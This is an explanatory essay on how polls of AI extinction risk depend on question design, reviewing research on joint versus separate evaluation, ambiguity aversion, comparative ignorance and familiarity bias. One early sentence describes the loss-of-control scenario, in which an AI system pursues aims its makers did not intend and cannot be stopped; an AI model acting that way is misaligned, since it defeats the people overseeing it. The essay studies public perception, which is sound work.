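# Whether AI risks are judged differently when set beside familiar hazards

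## What it means to judge AI risk alone or beside other hazards

US surveys in 2023 found a median estimate of about 15% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, but only about 4% of respondents named AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

Both figures appear in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release from a think tank that polls the public on AI. They come from separate polls with different questions. In April, people picked one cause from a list that included nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic alongside AI, while in June they gave a percentage for AI only.

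The extinction scenario that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which a system that plans better than any human pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. How likely that is remains disputed. Psychologists and pollsters face the narrower problem that people's answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Those answers matter outside psychology because public perception may affect which AI policies are viable, as Elsey and Moss (2024) point out in *British public perception of existential risks*. A politician who has seen only the 15% figure would probably have quite a different idea of what voters think from one who has seen only the 4% figure.

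Elicitation design is how someone asks for a judgment. It covers the wording, the order of the questions, the other hazards presented, the answer format, and any reward for accuracy.

### Separate and joint evaluation

Separate evaluation means judging one hazard on its own. Joint evaluation means judging two or more hazards together, by rating, ranking or choosing among them. Both terms come from research on how people value options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies in which people favored one of two options when they saw both side by side, but the other when they saw each alone.

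In one of these studies, participants imagined they owned a consulting firm and wanted to hire a programmer for a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 on average compared with $31,200. When each participant saw only one candidate, the average offer was higher for the one with better grades, at $32,700 compared with $26,800.

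Hsee and colleagues propose that some attributes are hard to judge alone. A candidate's score of 4.9 out of 5 is obviously good, but 70 programs could be a lot or a little until people see another candidate with 10, so experience counts for more when they can compare. Telling people the average, or the best and worst possible values, should have some of the same effect as showing them a second candidate.

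These findings may also apply to AI, because few people have any feel for whether a given chance of extinction is high or low. But the studies measured how desirable people found an option, and judgments of how likely an event is may not follow the same pattern.

The salary study's strength is that everyone answered in dollars, so only the number of candidates in view changed. An earlier study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White also changed how people responded. Its participants judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor, such as $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor, or $500 each. When they chose between the two, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Either seeing a second option or choosing instead of rating could have contributed to this reversal.

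The gap between the 15% and the 4% cannot measure how comparison alone affects people's judgment of AI, because the polls differed in other ways. The June poll asked for a percentage and set a limit of 2100, while the April poll asked people to pick from a list and had no time limit. The polls also used separate samples.

Hsee and colleagues also treat the distinction as a continuum, because a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones. Purely separate judgments of extinction risk hardly exist, since everyone who answers a question about AI has heard of nuclear war. Even the 15% figure departs slightly from separate judgment. The same questionnaire showed people a statement that mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and anyone who read it before estimating the risk from AI had those hazards in mind.

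### Five ways to bring in other hazards

"Compared with other hazards" can mean at least five things. A made-up question for each shows the difference:

- An earlier question about another hazard: "How worried are you about nuclear war?", and a page later, "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"
- A rating for every hazard on a list: "How likely is each of these to end humanity: nuclear weapons, a pandemic, climate change, AI?"
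- A forced choice: "Which one of these is most likely to cause human extinction?"
- Reference events, which are events with stated probabilities that help people place their own estimate: "A coin lands tails 1 time in 2, and lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?"
- A comparison named inside the question: "Should AI risk be a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war?"

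An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when nobody is asked to compare the two. Pew Research Center's guidance on question order describes shifts in both directions. In a 2008 poll, 88% of people were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated President George W. Bush, against 78% if they had not. Pew calls this a contrast effect, in which the order makes answers differ more. The order can also make answers more similar, which is called an assimilation effect. Also in 2008, 81% wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama if they had first answered a similar question about Democratic leaders, against 66% otherwise. A question about nuclear war could therefore raise or lower people's ratings of AI risk, and a pollster has to randomize the order to find out which.

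People who rate hazards one at a time can rate all of them high or all of them low. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were not concerned about any. A forced choice loses this information, because someone who thinks AI is nearly as dangerous as nuclear war and someone who thinks AI is harmless would both choose "nuclear war".

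The options in a question matter as well. YouGov (2022) asked people in Great Britain to choose between technology and an environmental cause, and gave AI and nuclear weaponry as the two examples of technology, so the result can't be used to isolate views about AI. Elsey and Moss used free recall instead, asking Britons to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. This way the pollster doesn't choose the hazards, though people still compare AI with whatever else comes to mind. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that a mention shows only that someone sees a risk, not how likely they think it is.

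Reference events, such as lightning, come with stated odds to give people a feel for small probabilities. People don't have to decide whether lightning matters more than AI.

When a survey question sets AI beside other hazards, disagreement is hard to interpret, because people can disagree for reasons other than doubting the risk. The best-known case is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in 2023. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". When Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the statement why they did, 23% disputed the risk itself, rejecting the idea that AI would cause extinction, while 36% thought other priorities were more important.

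### Familiar hazards with and without a known frequency

Lightning and nuclear war are familiar in different senses. Lightning and car accidents kill people every year. Officials count the deaths, and dividing the count by the population gives a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among the cases where it could have.

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are familiar because people have read about them, seen films about them, or lived through COVID-19. Some have happened at a smaller scale. The influenza of 1918, for example, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. But none has ever caused human extinction, and we can infer very little about the chance of extinction from a single human history without one. People could not have observed any other outcome, since an extinction would have left nobody to record it. Asteroids, which often appear on lists of these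 hazards, are harder to classify because scientists can estimate how often they hit the Earth, but no impact has ended our species.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two common ways researchers try to get around the missing base rate. One is to assume a mathematical pattern that links the size of an event to how often it happens, then extend it from small disasters to enormous ones. The other is to break the catastrophe into steps that have precedents, estimate the chance of each step given the one before, and multiply. Either way, the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Two published estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

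A survey that sets AI beside nuclear war compares one judgment with another, because neither has a record of past human extinctions from which to measure the risk. There may still be excellent reasons to rank nuclear war above AI. A survey that sets AI beside lightning includes a measured risk, but it is one person's lifetime risk rather than the risk of something that can happen to humanity only once. Familiarity may also affect judgments, for example through comparative ignorance, the hypothesis that people avoid betting on what they know little about when they contrast it with something they or others know better.

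### Probability, rank, worry and priority

Surveys on AI risk measure at least four quantities, which headlines tend to conflate. Probability is how likely someone thinks the event is. Rank is where they place the hazard among the others in the survey. Worry is how concerned they feel about it. Priority is how much attention or effort they think it should get, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone can do anything about it.

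The usual source of ambiguity is the question "How concerned are you?" Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, note that people could take it as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or a mix of these. They therefore asked separately about everyday worry and the likelihood of extinction. Pollsters still use the broader wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, but most of them could still think the threat improbable.

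When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, the ranking by likelihood differed from the ranking by concern. An act of God ranked third for likelihood, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but sixth for concern, at 42%. Perhaps some believers expect this to happen but don't fear it.

People can also want a risk treated as a priority without thinking it highly probable. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at Harvard who had come to hear Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people in the main analysis put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. But 93% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, so at least 36% must have put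 the chance below 40% and still wanted it treated as a priority. The audience was self-selected, so the poll provides almost no evidence about the public, but it is useful here because the same people answered both questions.

Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates, and the average was 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer of 50% can mean that someone has thought about the odds and judged them even, or that they have no idea.

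### How to read a number like 15%

There are no past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI causes extinction. A 15% chance of extinction from AI is therefore a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that it will happen. Other people can ask for the reasons behind the number, and new evidence should change it.

Suppose five people estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 from AI and from nuclear war. For AI they answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 25% and 48%. For nuclear war the same five, in the same order, answer 2%, 3%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median (middle) answer for AI is 15%, the mean is 18%, and the most common answer is 1%. If the same people are then asked which cause is more likely, all five pick nuclear war. Their two sets of answers are consistent, so one population could give AI a median estimate of 15% while only 4% pick it as the more likely cause.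 The 2023 figures come from two separate samples, so they cannot show whether this is what happened.

The format of the answer can matter as much as the list of hazards. The same probability can be written as 1% or "1 in 100", and 15% is about 1 in 7, but a scale of whole percentages has nothing between 0 and 1 in 100, whereas "1 in X" lets people give probabilities as low as they like. Such gaps are usually measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. 1 in 1,000 is one order of magnitude below 1 in 100, and 1 in a million is four below it.

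If the form now asked for "1 in X", the three people with the lowest estimates for AI might all write 1 in a million while the other two kept their estimates. The median would then drop from 15% to 1 in a million, more than five orders of magnitude, but the mean would fall only from 18% to about 14.6%.

The shift between the medians does not show which one is right. If the same people give both answers about the same event, at most one can be their considered view, and both may be mistaken. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable as such, and that the better one depends on the purpose. Joint evaluation offers more information, but that does not always improve judgment, because the contrast between options can also distort it and give some characteristics too much weight.

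Sometimes a broad conclusion holds even when the survey design changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI. The percentages varied with the wording and the answer options, and 37% of people chose a middle answer when Pew offered one. All five surveys still found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

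## Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance

People might rate AI lower on a list of hazards because the other items remind them how little they know about AI. Most people heard of nuclear war long before they heard of losing control of an AI system. This explanation comes from research by psychologists and economists on ambiguity aversion, a preference for betting on known rather than unknown probabilities. Ambiguity means uncertainty about the probability itself. A fair coin toss is uncertain but not ambiguous, because everyone knows that heads has a 50% chance.

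The gambling experiments are fairly good evidence that comparison changes what people will pay for a bet. They provide much less evidence about whether it changes how likely people think an event is, which is what surveys on AI usually measure.

### Ellsberg's two urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make and that standard decision theory rules out. The simplest case has two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The second contains 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportion. The player names a color, draws one ball from either urn without looking, and wins $100 if the color matches. Most people don't care which color they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn whether they bet on red or black.

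Suppose these choices reflect some probability r that a ball from the unknown urn is red. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that r is less than 1/2. Preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − r, the probability of black, is less than 1/2, so r must be greater than 1/2. Since r can't be both, no single probability is consistent with both choices.

This is a problem for the usual way of measuring belief. Expected utility theory assumes that people value a bet by weighting the worth of each outcome by its probability, so an observer should be able to infer someone's probabilities from their bets. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from choices like these, even roughly. He thought many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

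Theorists disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. One argument that they are starts from the fact that a player can pick the color by flipping a fair coin. The ball then matches with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn seems no worse than the known one. But Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, point out that many sophisticated people stick to their choices after being reminded that they conflict with the theory. Perhaps these people care about how good their evidence is as well as which way it points.

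Ambiguity aversion is also far from universal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) cites estimates from an earlier experiment in which most participants' choices were compatible with expected utility theory. Most of the others clearly departed from it, but some of them sought ambiguity rather than avoiding it. An average can therefore show aversion even when only a minority of people are averse.

### From competence to comparison

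Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because people often choose ambiguous bets over clear ones. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, recruited 23 students who knew a lot about football and little about politics, or the reverse. The students predicted the results of football games and of state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and gave each prediction a probability. Later they ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on a prediction in their strong subject, one on a prediction in their weak subject, and one on drawing a winning chip from a box.

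Only the chip had a precisely known probability, but on average the students ranked their strong subject first, the chip second and their weak subject third. Bets on the strong subject would have won less often than bets on the chip (60% versus 69%), because the students were most overconfident about what they knew best.

Heath and Tversky explain the ranking with their competence hypothesis. When people judge two bets equally likely to win, they prefer the one on a subject they feel they know. The proposed reason is credit and blame. A football fan can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, while someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a lucky guess and may look foolish after a bad one. A player betting on the unknown urn is like the person who knows nothing about football, because somebody could know the number of red balls and the player doesn't.

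Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed the comparative ignorance hypothesis, which holds that ambiguity aversion comes from a contrast. When people judge an uncertain event on its own, they try to estimate its likelihood and pay fairly little attention to the quality of their evidence. When they compare it with an event they know more about, the bet on the less familiar event becomes less attractive, or the bet on the familiar one becomes more attractive. Comparing themselves with better-informed people can have the same effect.

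To test it, Fox and Tversky asked 141 Stanford undergraduates the most they would pay for a ticket that won $100 if someone drew a chip of a particular color from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 chips in an unknown mix. A third of the design was joint evaluation, with students pricing both tickets. The other two groups each priced only one. Arlo-Costa and Helzner give the mean prices:

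| Ticket | Priced together | Priced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known bag | $24.34 | $17.94 |
| Unknown bag | $14.85 | $18.42 |

Students who saw both bags would pay an average of $9.49 more for the one with known contents. Among students who saw only one bag, those shown the unknown bag would pay an average of 48 cents more than those shown the known bag, so the aversion to ambiguity disappeared.

The comparison lowered the price of the unknown bag by $3.57 and raised the price of the known bag by $6.40, so nearly two thirds of the change came from the known bag. If a poll finds a wider gap between nuclear war and AI when people see both, the rating of AI might have fallen, the rating of nuclear war might have risen, or both. A forced choice between the two can't show which changed. To find out, a pollster needs separate groups to judge each hazard alone, in the same format.

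*Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* (Dolan and Jones, 2002) summarizes two further studies by Fox and Tversky. One repeated the two-bag experiment with real money and had similar results. The other used a bag with 10 white balls and 20 that were red or blue in an unknown mix, so a bet on white had a 1 in 3 chance of winning, while a bet on red could have any chance from 0 to 2 in 3. Its results also fitted the hypothesis, particularly for the bets that were more likely to win.

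### Replications and criticism

The finding that the gap disappears completely has not held up well. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people still paid more for bets with known probabilities when they evaluated each bet separately, although the gap was larger when they evaluated the bets together. This supports the weaker hypothesis that comparison increases ambiguity aversion but isn't its only cause. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports that comparative ignorance also affected outcomes in an experimental market.

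Güney and Newell (2019), in *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, tested what happens when people see more than two bets by asking Americans online how much they would pay to play an imaginary game with a $100 prize. The game used boxes of black and yellow balls, some with a known mix of colors and some with an unknown mix. Counting everyone's answers, people would pay an average of $36.60 for the known box when they saw it beside the unknown one, and $25.10 when they saw it alone. When three other boxes were also on the screen, the average was $26.60, close to the price when they saw it alone. The price of the unknown box hardly changed.

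The extra boxes contained partial information. In one, for example, the 60 balls were equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Adding just one such box had no clear effect on the gap. In another experiment, adding three boxes whose contents were mostly known also lowered the price of the known box, but the gap may have narrowed by chance. Güney and Newell suggest that people who see several boxes may judge each one more on its own merits. If the same is true of hazards, asking about AI and nuclear war as a pair could produce a stronger contrast than YouGov's list of nine causes of extinction, even though the list contains more comparisons.

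Their results also depended on how people stated a price. When people said how much they would pay to play, the gap was smaller in separate than in joint evaluation, but this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. It was even less clear when people said how much they would accept instead of playing.

Dolan and Jones found no support for the comparative ignorance hypothesis. Their 93 students at Newcastle University priced gambles with a £10 prize, and each student then had one gamble settled for real. The known chances of winning ran from 5% to 95%, and each ambiguous gamble had a range of chances centered on one of these, such as 60% to 100% for the 80% chance. Dolan and Jones added each student's prices for the 80% and 20% gambles, and did the same for the matching ambiguous gambles. The median total was £0.70 higher for the known gambles when the same students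 priced both kinds and £1.55 higher when separate groups priced them, whereas the hypothesis predicts a larger gap when the same students price both.

Dolan and Jones suggest a possible reason. People who priced only some of the bets in Fox and Tversky's three-color study still knew that the bag allowed both clear and vague ones, whereas the Newcastle students who priced one kind of gamble knew nothing about the other. Comparative ignorance may depend on which bets people have to price, and the effect may appear only if everyone knows that the alternatives exist. Dolan and Jones proposed this after seeing their results, so it needs its own test. If correct, it would make the comparative ignorance hypothesis more relevant to surveys, because people asked only about AI already know that nuclear war is possible.

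Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large price gap between known and unknown bags even when students evaluated them separately. They asked 97 Carnegie Mellon University students to price a game with a $55 prize, and each student's first question concerned only one bag. In one pair of groups, the average price was $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one. In another pair, it was $13.65 and $6.40. The gap remained after they removed students who had given inconsistent answers.

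These students received their questionnaires by class section, so differences between the sections could have contributed to the gap. Later questions also described mixtures of the two bags, so a student who read ahead would have had a comparison in mind. Still, the gap is big enough to cast doubt on the claim that people pay little attention to ambiguity when they judge a bet on its own.

Fox and Tversky had anticipated such findings, noting that someone who sees only the unknown urn may imagine a 50–50 urn to compare it with. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any gap in separate evaluation to an imagined comparison. Fox and Weber, whom Arlo-Costa and Helzner quote, make a prediction that is easier to test. They argue that people judge the first item in a questionnaire on its own and then use it as context for later items, where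 the preference for the familiar should therefore be stronger. A pollster could test this by randomizing whether AI or nuclear war comes first.

Comparison may also matter less when nobody could know the answer. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which is about something knowable, from aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance. It describes three bets: a draw from a 50–50 urn, a draw from an urn with an unknown mix, and a guess at the majority color in the unknown urn. Someone with no reason to favor either color should give all three a 50% chance of winning. But the guess at the majority color involves no chance, because the urn's contents are already fixed, whereas someone who bets on the minority color in a single draw can still win by luck.

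In experiments by Fox and colleagues, ambiguity-averse people who felt ignorant preferred bets that depended more on chance, and this preference was stronger the less they thought they knew. They also describe a study by Chow and Sarin in which people would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds if nobody had cut the apples open than if someone else had already counted the seeds. The bettor knows equally little in both cases, but a wrong guess is more embarrassing when somebody else knows the answer.

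People could see AI risk as either knowable or random. Someone who thinks specialists could work out whether an AI system will turn against people may feel ignorant by comparison. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on accidents and decisions that nobody can foresee may have less reason to feel embarrassed. Fox and colleagues found that describing the same bet as more knowable or more random changed its appeal, so how a survey describes an AI scenario might matter as much as which other hazards it lists.

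### From urns to AI

If comparative ignorance is to explain why people would call AI less likely when they see it beside nuclear war, four things have to be true:

1. People find the risk from AI more ambiguous than the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic.
2. Seeing the hazards together makes people notice how little they know about AI.
3. Noticing this changes how they respond.
4. The change appears in the probabilities they state.

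None of the experiments above measured how ambiguous people find AI risk. Ellsberg's description of ambiguity, which Fox and colleagues quote, refers to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. Information about AI risk is probably worse than information about nuclear war on most of these counts, because the systems that worry researchers most may not exist yet. But people can know a lot about nuclear weapons without knowing the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and neither hazard has a record of past extinctions from which to estimate its risk.

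Asking people to compare AI with nuclear war resembles offering them two urns with unknown contents, one of which they have heard more about. The competence hypothesis suggests that this familiarity could still affect their judgments, since Heath and Tversky's football fans preferred betting on their own vague predictions to betting on a lottery with known odds. Comparing AI with lightning or a coin toss would be closer to Ellsberg's contrast between known and unknown odds. To check whether AI is more ambiguous, pollsters could ask people for their best guess of each hazard's probability and the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. If the ranges for AI are no wider, ambiguity can't explain much of the difference in how people judge the hazards.

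A list of hazards may plausibly make people notice their ignorance about AI, but other features of a questionnaire could do the same. Fox and Tversky's hypothesis covers comparison with better-informed people, so a question that begins by describing what AI experts believe could remind people of their ignorance even if it mentions no other hazard. Noticing a gap in their knowledge also may not always put people off. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* presents a model in which unanswered questions capture attention, and people avoid a bet if those questions are unpleasant to think about but may seek it out if they are pleasant. Extinction is presumably unpleasant to think about, but some people may enjoy speculating about machines that are smarter than humans.

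If people do respond to the contrast, their ratings of familiar hazards might change instead of their rating of AI. Güney and Newell found that the price of the known box changed while the price of the unknown box stayed about the same. By analogy, the rating of nuclear war might rise while the rating of AI stayed the same, so AI would drop in the ranking even though nobody had become less worried about it.

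Ambiguity aversion also depends on the size of the probability. In Dolan and Jones's experiment, students who priced both kinds of gamble preferred known chances when they were likely to win, but showed no clear preference when the chance was 20% or less. The median estimate of 15% for extinction from AI falls in that range. Many people show no ambiguity aversion, so any effect on the average would have to come from the rest.

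### Why a price is not a probability

The claim that the contrast changes stated probabilities is the weakest part of the argument, because Fox and Tversky's participants stated what they would pay, not how likely they thought each event was. Expected utility theory lets us infer beliefs from prices, but it fails for Ellsberg's urns, so the inference fails there too. Heath and Tversky note that Ellsberg's example shows that people prefer to bet on the clear event, but doesn't prove that they think it more probable.

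Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI catastrophe that people survive. They normally pay exactly what a bet is worth on average. They would pay $20 for a ticket that wins $100 if they draw a red chip from a bag of 20 red and 80 white chips, and $80 for a ticket that wins $100 if they draw a white one. But they dislike betting on AI because they feel they don't understand it. They would pay only $15 for a ticket that wins $100 if the catastrophe happens, and $70 for one that wins $100 if it doesn't.

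An observer who treated the first price as a probability would infer that this person gives the catastrophe a 15% chance, and one who used the second price would infer 30%, though the person believed 20% all along. If their estimate had fallen to 15%, the price of the ticket against the catastrophe should have risen to $85. Aversion to a subject lowers both prices, whereas a change in belief moves them in opposite directions.

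Heath and Tversky found this pattern in real prices. They asked Stanford students to price bets with a $15 prize on the share of undergraduates who received campus housing at Stanford and at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The median price was $7.50 for the bet that the share at Stanford was above 85%, and $10 for the bet that it was below. For Las Vegas, with a threshold of 70%, the prices were $3 and $7. The students preferred to bet on Stanford. They couldn't have thought both statements about Stanford were likelier than both statements about Las Vegas, since exactly one statement about each university is essentially bound to be true. Across 12 such pairs of topics, they paid nearly 20% more to bet on the familiar one.

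The experiment with football and politics also separates belief from willingness to bet. The students first stated their probabilities under a scoring rule that rewarded accuracy, and Heath and Tversky then matched the bets to those numbers. Students who gave the same probability for two predictions still preferred to bet on the one in their strong subject. Understated confidence in that subject is an unlikely explanation, because the students were more overconfident about it than about the other.

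Comparison may still change the probabilities people state. Fox and Levav argue in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment* that people judging likelihood may favor familiar events for other reasons. But the bag experiments can't establish that comparison changes stated probabilities, and anyone who cites them to explain a lower percentage for AI is assuming this effect, which is the step that most needs evidence.

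To test whether comparison lowers people's belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, pollsters could randomly assign respondents to judge AI alone or beside nuclear war. Within each condition, half would estimate the percentage chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and half the chance that it doesn't. If comparison does lower belief, the average estimate for a catastrophe should fall when AI is judged beside nuclear war, and the average for no catastrophe should rise. If both averages fall, so that they add up to less than 100%, discomfort with the subject is probably affecting people's estimates.

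### Losses and insurance

Most of these experiments offered a prize, but an AI catastrophe is a loss, and ambiguity aversion for losses can lead people to give AI risk more priority. Heath and Tversky report a study by Parayre and Kahneman in which people chose between a 7.5% chance of losing $100 and a chance somewhere between 0 and 15% of losing the same amount. Two thirds preferred the known chance. If people dislike a vague risk more than a clear one, they should be willing to pay more to remove it. Showing them AI and nuclear war together could then increase the amount they want to spend on reducing AI risk, even if they still think nuclear war is more likely.

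The preference reversed when the loss was likely. When participants chose between a 90% chance of losing and a chance between 80% and 100%, 47% preferred the vague risk and 22% the clear one. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may similarly take some comfort in thinking that the odds are uncertain.

An insurer who charges more for a vague risk could be showing ambiguity aversion, or could think the loss is more likely than the official estimate. Heath and Tversky tested the second possibility. They asked people to imagine running a department in an insurance company, where a business wanted cover against a $100,000 loss from a defective product. In both versions of the story, their best estimate of the chance of a defect was 1%, but in one they felt confident about its precision and in the other they felt considerable uncertainty about it. In the confident version, 45% of participants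 expected their next estimate to be higher, compared with 75% in the uncertain version.

Charging more for an ambiguous risk can be sensible even for an insurer that doesn't dislike ambiguity. Suppose an insurer thinks the true chance of a loss could equally well be 0.5%, 1% or 6%. It may well give the middle figure, 1%, as its best estimate. But the average is 2.5%, so the expected loss on a $100,000 policy is $2,500 instead of $1,000. The insurer should therefore charge more for this policy than for one with a well-established 1% chance of loss.

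The shift went the other way for likely losses. When the best estimate was 90%, 58% of people who felt uncertain expected the next estimate to be lower, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. Uncertainty seems to pull estimates toward the middle of the scale. Parayre and Kahneman found something similar when they asked people to judge likelihood without numbers. 47% thought an event with a chance between 0 and 10% was more probable than one with a chance of exactly 5%, and 28% thought the reverse.

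This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that ambiguity affects beliefs as well as bets, and it counts against the explanation that comparative ignorance was supposed to provide. If seeing nuclear war beside AI reminds people that they know little about AI, the comparison might raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, say from 1% to 3%. But the experiments changed what people read about the quality of an estimate and didn't set one hazard beside another, so this prediction is also untested.

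A dislike of vague losses doesn't determine how people would divide a budget. An insurance policy pays out once the loss has happened, but research on AI safety might fail, and people may be just as unsure about whether it works as about the risk itself. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could be especially eager to remove the danger from AI and still prefer to spend money on pandemic vaccines, because they have a better idea of what the money would buy.

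## Familiarity and the way hazards are grouped

Most of the gambling experiments measured what people would pay, so they don't show whether comparison changes how likely people think an event is. Experiments that measured judgments of likelihood directly show that it can. People choosing the likelier of two events tend to favor the one they know better, and the probability they give an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Almost all of this evidence comes from judgments about basketball games, elections, weather and similar topics, so applying it to AI is an inference.

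### Choosing the likelier event

Fox and Levav asked 135 business students at Duke University about upcoming games against a local rival, the University of North Carolina (UNC). Duke students follow men's basketball closely, but most know very little about fencing. One group chose whether Duke was more likely to beat UNC at basketball or at fencing, and 75% chose basketball. Another group chose whether UNC was more likely to beat Duke at basketball or at fencing, and 44% chose basketball. If 75% of students think Duke has a better chance at basketball than at fencing, only 25% should think UNC has a better chance at basketball.

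This is familiarity bias, the tendency, when comparing two events, to judge the better-known one more likely. It is incoherent because people favor the familiar event when the question is whether it will happen, and favor it again when the question is whether it won't. The share of one group who choose the familiar event and the share of the other group who choose its opposite should add up to 100%. In Fox and Levav's surveys the total was always higher:

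| Familiar and less familiar subject | Chose the familiar event | Chose its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke basketball and Duke fencing | 75% | 44% | 119% |
| A well-known and a little-known mutual fund | 38% | 73% | 111% |
| Local and distant temperatures | 50% | 63% | 113% |
| Oscars for best picture and best foreign film | 76% | 48% | 124% |
| The next US and British elections | 64% | 76% | 140% |
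| College basketball teams from Duke's league and another | 59% | 74% | 133% |

Familiar events also tend to matter more to people, which could have contributed to these results. In another study, Fox and Levav therefore varied the amount of evidence themselves. They described two employees suspected of stealing a laptop. Three facts about employee A suggested guilt and three suggested innocence, while all six facts about employee B were neutral. When one group was asked who was more likely to be guilty, 79% chose employee A. When another group was asked who was more likely to be innocent, 41% chose employee A, about twice the 21% that would have been consistent with the first group's answers.

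The bias shrank or disappeared when people gave percentages. In the election survey, 64% thought a Democrat was more likely to win the next US presidential election than the Labour Party was to win the next British one. When another group estimated the chance of each, 64% gave Labour the higher number, with ties split evenly. The totals for the election and college basketball surveys fell to 109% and 88%, neither clearly different from 100%. Everyone who gave percentages judged both events together, so seeing two events side by side isn't enough to produce the bias, and the question "Which is more likely?" seems to be responsible.

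### Why the familiar event can win both ways

Fox and Levav's explanation builds on support theory, which Tversky and Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description calls to mind a certain strength of evidence, written s. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

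P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone has read a lot about nuclear weapons, including reasons to think they could end humanity and reasons to think they won't. Their support for extinction from nuclear war is 20, and their support for no such extinction is 80. They know less about AI, so the figures are 5 and 15. The formula gives a 20% chance of extinction from nuclear war and a 25% chance from AI. But if a pollster asks which is more likely to end humanity, the person may compare the 20 with the 5 and choose nuclear war. If asked which is more likely not to end humanity, they may compare the 80 with the 15 and choose nuclear war again.

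People needn't ignore the other side of the evidence completely for this to happen. In Fox and Levav's model they rank each event by

a × log s(event) − b × log s(its opposite)

where a and b are the weights they give to evidence for and against. The weights are equal when people estimate percentages, but b is smaller than a when they choose the likelier event. In the example, nuclear war still wins both comparisons if b is half of a.

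Researchers can test for familiarity bias by asking one group whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction, and a second group which is more likely *not* to cause it. If 80% of the first group choose nuclear war because it is more familiar, more than 20% of the second group should choose it too. If the second figure is close to 20%, familiarity bias probably isn't why people choose nuclear war.

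People might read "more likely not to end humanity" in the second question as "less likely to end humanity", and Fox and Levav suspect that this kind of rephrasing would hide the bias. Their participants tended to choose the familiar event when asked which of two was more likely, and the unfamiliar one when asked which was *less* likely. Someone who rephrases the question about humanity would therefore choose AI, and the two groups' answers would look coherent. A better version might ask which is more likely, that humanity gets through the century without going extinct from AI, or that it gets through without going extinct from nuclear war.

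AI also may not be the unfamiliar hazard for everyone. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know plenty about AI but have no idea how it could kill everybody. Fox and Levav's account depends on how much evidence people can think of for and against extinction, and asking whether they have used AI wouldn't measure that.

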